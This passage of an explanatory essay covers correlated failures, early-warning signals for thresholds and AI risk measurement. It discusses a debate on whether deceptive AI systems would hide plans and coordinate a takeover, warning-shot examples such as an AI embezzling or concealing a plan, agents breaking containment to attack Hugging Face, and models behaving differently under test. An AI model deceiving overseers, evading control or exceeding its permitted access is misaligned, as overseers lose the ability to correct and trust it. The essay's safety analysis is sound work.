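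### Identical systems fail together

Uniformity has the opposite effect to a wide spread of thresholds. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each system fails independently on one day in 100. About ten hospitals fail on a typical day, and 30 almost never fail at once. If they all use the same product with the same failure rate, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but on that day no hospital can help another.

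On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The crashes affected fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they caused so much disruption because large organisations used the same product for essential work.

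CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1% of the affected machines first and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed. In a staged release, identical machines reach the threshold at different times, so the developer can stop after the first failures and protect the rest. This works only if the developer waits long enough between stages for a fault to show.

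AI models are becoming a shared component of this kind. Among the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, about 45% use Anthropic's models and about 41% use OpenAI's. A flaw in one widely used model would reach a large share of companies at once. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct every copy simultaneously, which nobody can do for an open-weight model.

### Do similar AI systems give fewer warnings?

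Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the most advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one, and competitors would imitate a method that had already worked. Hubinger concluded that if one system was deceptive, the others probably would be too. They could wait to act together until people could no longer recover, so there might be no earlier failure to serve as a warning.

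Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that systems with similar designs could still behave differently, because developers train them further for different tasks. He also listed several ways a warning could arise. A deceptive system might be too incompetent to hide its plan, it might act early because its developer was about to replace it, or a person or another AI system might expose it. Shah thought that similarity would remove only the warnings that come from other AI systems. He expected there to be no warnings at all only if capability jumped.

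Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed that a jump was necessary. He argued that if systems become good at deceiving and at judging their own chances before they become able to seize power, they won't try to seize it until they are likely to succeed, even if every ability grows smoothly. He compared them to a ship's crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

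Differences between systems would weaken Kokotajlo's argument. Suppose that each system acts once it judges its chance of success to be 90%. If all systems share one accurate judgement, the first attempt fails only 10% of the time. But suppose 100 different systems make judgements that vary with a standard deviation of one unit on the logarithmic scale of the S-shaped formula. The most overconfident system then acts when its true chance is only about 42%, so the first attempt fails more often than not. A hundred copies of one model would probably make the same mistake together, which gives people one chance to learn from it.

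Shah accepted that there might be no failed attempt to take over the world before a successful one. He expected lesser warnings instead, and gave these probabilities on the assumptions that capability did not jump and that nobody had already solved the problem:

| Kind of warning | Example | Shah's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | A cleaning robot hides dust under a rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
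| Comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI system blows up a building and hides its plan | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | – | 20% |

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how people would respond. Kokotajlo had reserved the term "warning shot" for events that killed people or cost millions of dollars, because he thought milder ones would make institutions only a little more careful. Shah thought clear evidence could create agreement among experts even without serious harm, and Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition.

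The containment failures of 2026 support Shah on this point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much less damage than his third category requires, yet OpenAI paused some of its training and other developers searched their records. But about 700 agents took part in that attack, so similar systems can act together, as Hubinger expected. The incidents are weaker evidence about hidden intentions, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would have left no trace in those records.

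In a later podcast interview that Rodriguez published, Kokotajlo describes a more concentrated future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading models. He says this amounts to "basically 10 minds" making almost every decision. With so few distinct systems, one flawed model could control a large share of those decisions, and there would be few others whose earlier mistakes could reveal the flaw.

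## Detecting a threshold before it is crossed

If a few similar AI systems could fail together, people need a warning that does not depend on watching an earlier system fail. Fermi had one, because he could calculate from each morning's reading how far his pile was from critical. Ecologists usually have no formula that gives, in advance, the threshold at which a lake or fishery will suddenly collapse, so they have looked for signs that appear near many kinds of threshold, whatever the mechanism.

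### Slower recovery

The best-known sign of an approaching threshold is critical slowing down, which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described in an influential 2009 review. A lake in a stable state recovers from small shocks, such as a storm that stirs up the water. As it nears certain thresholds, the processes that restore it weaken and each recovery takes longer. At the threshold, the lake stops recovering and shifts to a different state.

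Nobody has to shock the lake on purpose to see this, because the weather does so all the time. Let x be the distance of a reading from its normal value, and a the share of x that remains at the next reading:

next x = a · x + new shock

Here a is also the correlation between neighbouring readings, so successive readings become more alike as recovery slows. The fluctuations grow too. If V is the variance of x (the average of x²) and S is the variance of the shocks, each reading carries over a² · V from the previous one and adds S. In a steady state the two parts add up to V, so

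V = S / (1 − a²)

| Correlation between neighbouring readings (a) | Readings until half of a shock has gone | Variance, in multiples of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can see a and V rise without knowing what causes the threshold.

### An experiment on a whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*) tested the theory by changing the fish in Peter Lake. The lake covers six acres (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*) and is in Michigan's Upper Peninsula (Seekell 2023). It contained mostly small fish that eat water fleas. Largemouth bass eat small fish, so more bass should mean larger water fleas, which graze more heavily on algae. The researchers left nearby Paul Lake, which already had many adult bass, alone as a comparison, since unusual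 weather would affect both lakes.

Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches in summer 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake also had about 1,280 young bass. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its small fish, water fleas and algae.

The researchers looked for warnings by measuring chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and calculating each day's statistics from the previous 28 days. Around the end of June 2009, consecutive readings in Peter Lake became almost perfectly correlated and the recovery rate fell close to zero. The variance was much higher than in Paul Lake for most of that summer. The signals returned in 2010 and lasted until late July.

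The clearest signals began almost 14 months before the two lakes became alike, when the change was complete. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. Carpenter and colleagues did not establish when the lake passed the point of no return, or test whether removing bass at the first signal would have stopped the change, so even for this experiment it is unknown how much warning the signals gave before that point.

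Conditions for detection were also unusually good, because Carpenter and colleagues changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake for comparison. They warn that the signals may fail if something pushes a system across its threshold too fast or if measurements are poor.

### False alarms and missed thresholds

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often rising variance misleads. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. They then ran each model 500 times and checked whether a rise in variance could tell the two apart:

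| Record | Readings | Collapses caught if 5% of stable runs give a false alarm | False alarms if the method catches 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

A method that catches 5% of collapses while raising false alarms in 5% of stable cases is no better than guessing. Even the best of these results would be hard to use. Suppose one lake in twenty is approaching a threshold. At the rates for the simulated population, a survey of 1,000 lakes would produce about 13 correct alarms and 48 false ones. Boettiger and Hastings did better by testing directly which of the two models fitted the data. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, their test caught 61% of collapses in the simulated population, 34% in the water fleas and all of those in the ice-core record.

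Some thresholds give no true signal. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, distinguish four ways a system can tip. Recovery from small disturbances slows when a gradual change reduces the system's stability. It need not slow when random fluctuations push a stable system past the threshold, when conditions change faster than the system can adjust, or when one large shock moves it into another state. In some models, recovery even speeds up near the threshold, so the variance falls.

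Collapses that happen by chance can also seem to be preceded by warning signs. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions and picked out 266 that died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and correlation beforehand, although no threshold was approaching. A population dies out by chance only through a quick run of bad steps, which resembles slow recovery. Anyone who studies only past collapses will therefore overrate these signals. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) adds that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

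People can make the same mistake when they judge the alert that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, because they already know that an attack followed.

Field data have been discouraging. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine long-monitored lakes. They found the kind of transition the theory describes in only four of the 18 cases, and they consider even that classification a best guess. Most warning signals predicted transitions no better than chance. One machine-learning program detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but also falsely signaled one in 80% of the records that had none.

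Detecting these signals also requires long records. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 readings for each estimate of variance or correlation, and suggest starting with estimates that each cover half the record. A record should therefore contain 60 to 100 readings, which takes five to eight years for a monthly statistic. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in any business function for only about a year, which gives at most 26 readings, and the change of wording during that time could produce a false trend.

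### Which AI thresholds could give this signal

Critical slowing down requires a system that has a normal state and returns to it. Some of the thresholds in earlier sections fit this description. In the model where AI becomes more valuable as more firms use it, suppose that a temporary discount attracts some extra firms. After it ends, a few leave at each review of their spending, and each departure makes the system slightly less useful to the others. With the spread of $1,500 used earlier, adoption jumps once it passes about 36%, and recovery slows on the way there:

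| Share of firms using the system | Extra firms left after one review | Reviews until half have left | Variance, in multiples of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 85% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 35% | 99% | 56 | 41 |

This measurement could help show whether a jump lies ahead. If the effects of discounts or brief outages on adoption last longer each year, firms are probably influencing each other strongly. But if firms review their spending once a quarter and 25% of them use the system, half the extra firms attracted by a discount take about a year to leave. AI capability grows by 14 index points in that year, so adoption may cross the threshold before the slower recovery becomes visible.

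Slower recovery near a threshold shows up sooner in a software team's queue. If a team can handle 100 reports a week and 50 extra ones arrive at once, it clears the extra work in about one week when 50 reports normally arrive, five weeks when 90 do, and 50 weeks when 99 do. Skills also recover more slowly near a threshold in Battu's model. A person who doesn't use AI regains half of a small loss of skill in about 0.24 units of time. When AI use is 0.58, just below the level at which skill collapses, this takes 7 units. An employer could measure how quickly skills recover by testing people after a period of unusually heavy AI use.

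It is doubtful that slowing down would give useful warning of a threshold in self-improving AI. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement does fade more slowly as the reproduction number approaches one. But each development cycle provides about one reading, so with a two-month cycle, 30 readings would take five years.

Some systems don't recover from shocks, so testers can't use slowing recovery as a warning that a threshold is near. Fraud that would lose money doesn't happen, so there are no fluctuations to study, and the useful measurement is the cost per success. A model's success rate on a 32-step cyberattack doesn't return to a normal level after a shock, so testers have to measure the reliability of the steps directly. A new model release is closer to a shock, because it can move an outcome across its threshold in a day.

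### OpenAI's cyber levels

AI developers mostly use a different method, which is to name levels of dangerous capability in advance, test new models against them, and promise stricter safeguards when a model reaches one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

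GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at its launch, on 5 February 2026. The company described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. The confirmation came 208 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, but only 25 days after OpenAI had said that Critical was possible.

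Much of OpenAI's visible response came late in that interval. The High level had given the company a long warning, but it paused training and began rewriting its safety rules only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, more than five months after the February launch. The attack began 27 days before the company said that Astra might be at Critical. The incident also prompted OpenAI to pause, on 7 August, internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It began releasing the model on 3 September, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

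The warning was also useful only to people who acted at the lower level, High. The agency in the invented timetable needs 79 days to respond. If it had started when OpenAI declared High, it would have finished about four months before Critical, but if it had waited until OpenAI could not rule out Critical, it would have finished 54 days too late.

The seven-month figure comes from one interval, and the next could be shorter. At 14 index points a year, 208 days corresponds to about eight points. At 29 points a year, METR's recent trend, eight points would take only about 100 days. The names of the levels also don't show how much harm increases from one level to the next. Developers choose where to put a level, and it doesn't have to match a threshold in the outside world.

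### When tests run out

In general, if a model fails a test that is easier than a dangerous task, its developer can reasonably conclude that it has not reached the dangerous level of capability. Once a model passes the hardest test available, the developer knows only that its ability exceeds what the test measures, and cannot rule out that it has reached the dangerous level.

METR's time horizon measurements have reached the limit of its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only "at least 16 hours". In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with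 its current tasks.

An example shows how quickly such an estimate deteriorates. Suppose that a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task, and that testers have ten tasks of 16 hours each:

| Tasks solved | Best estimate of the horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 4 to 70 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours | 20 to 6,300 hours |
| 10 of 10 | none | above 36 hours |

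The estimate is most precise when the model fails about half the time. When it fails rarely, one lucky or unlucky attempt changes the result greatly. The test could then give the same score whether or not the model had crossed a threshold anywhere between 20 and 6,300 hours.

Longer tasks would restore the measurement for a while. UK AISI and Anthropic have both estimated that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that pace, tasks four times as long would last about another eight months. AISI needed five months to build its hardest network, so testers would have to start building the next set of tasks almost as soon as they finished one.

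### From test scores to harm

Even a test with no ceiling measures ability, whereas most people care about harm. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess the risk of catastrophes, which it defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer needs some way to estimate deaths and damage from a test score.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. It concludes that a benchmark can show that an ability exists, but not how likely people are to use it or how much damage would follow. Harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Participants also worried that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

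Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of making the link. One starts from a specific scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimates

expected damage per year = attacks per year × chance of success × damage per success

Experts first estimate these numbers from past attacks that didn't use advanced AI, then judge how far a given benchmark score would raise each one. A computer randomly samples their estimates many times to produce a range of possible damage. The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It can include defences and be used to calculate the probability that harm exceeds a set limit.

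Both approaches depend on how the causes are connected, and most current models assume that the numbers in them vary independently. This assumption can greatly affect the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI triples the number of attacks and a 50% chance that it leaves it unchanged, and that the same is true of the success rate and the damage per success. If the three are independent, expected damage rises eightfold. If all three triple together or not at all, it rises 14-fold, and the chance of a 27-fold rise goes from 12.5% to 50%. Better AI may well increase all three at once. A model with ten uncertain numbers has 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has data on most of them.

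Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so without extensions they cannot represent an effect that strengthens its own cause. For example, adoption can encourage more adoption, and AI research can speed up AI research. A model without these loops could give sensible estimates for years and then miss the threshold.

Data may also become harder to interpret. Incident databases rarely record what AI contributed to an attack. As more attackers use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison, making it harder to estimate how much damage AI adds. Jackson and colleagues do not claim to have solved these problems. They recommend designing benchmarks around particular risks, and they think it is useful to work out a causal pathway even before it can be quantified, because this shows which step limits the harm.

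### Whether a warning leads to action

A correct warning can still have little effect. COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even though cheap measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring sewage are available. Some researchers who want to halt work on AI more intelligent than people conclude that there may never be an event that is shocking enough, early enough and clearly enough AI's fault to prompt the response they think necessary.

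Cyberattacks show why it can be hard to detect a threshold before it is crossed. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States shut it down after criminals locked its billing systems. The attack never reached the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. People reacted much more to the disruption they could see than to the technical severity of the attack.

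A series of growing attacks might never cause a decisive reaction, because people get used to each one. Also, if AI helped somebody create a dangerous virus, investigators might never establish that it did, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19. And an attack that clearly involved AI could lead governments to spend more on AI for defence instead of slowing its development.

Under this argument, a response succeeds only if it is strong enough to stop superintelligence. By a lower standard, the attack on Hugging Face was an effective warning, since OpenAI and Anthropic both responded within weeks. But each company could act alone, with measures it already had. A law or an international agreement needs many people's consent, and if nobody has drafted one before the event, the public may lose interest before it is ready.
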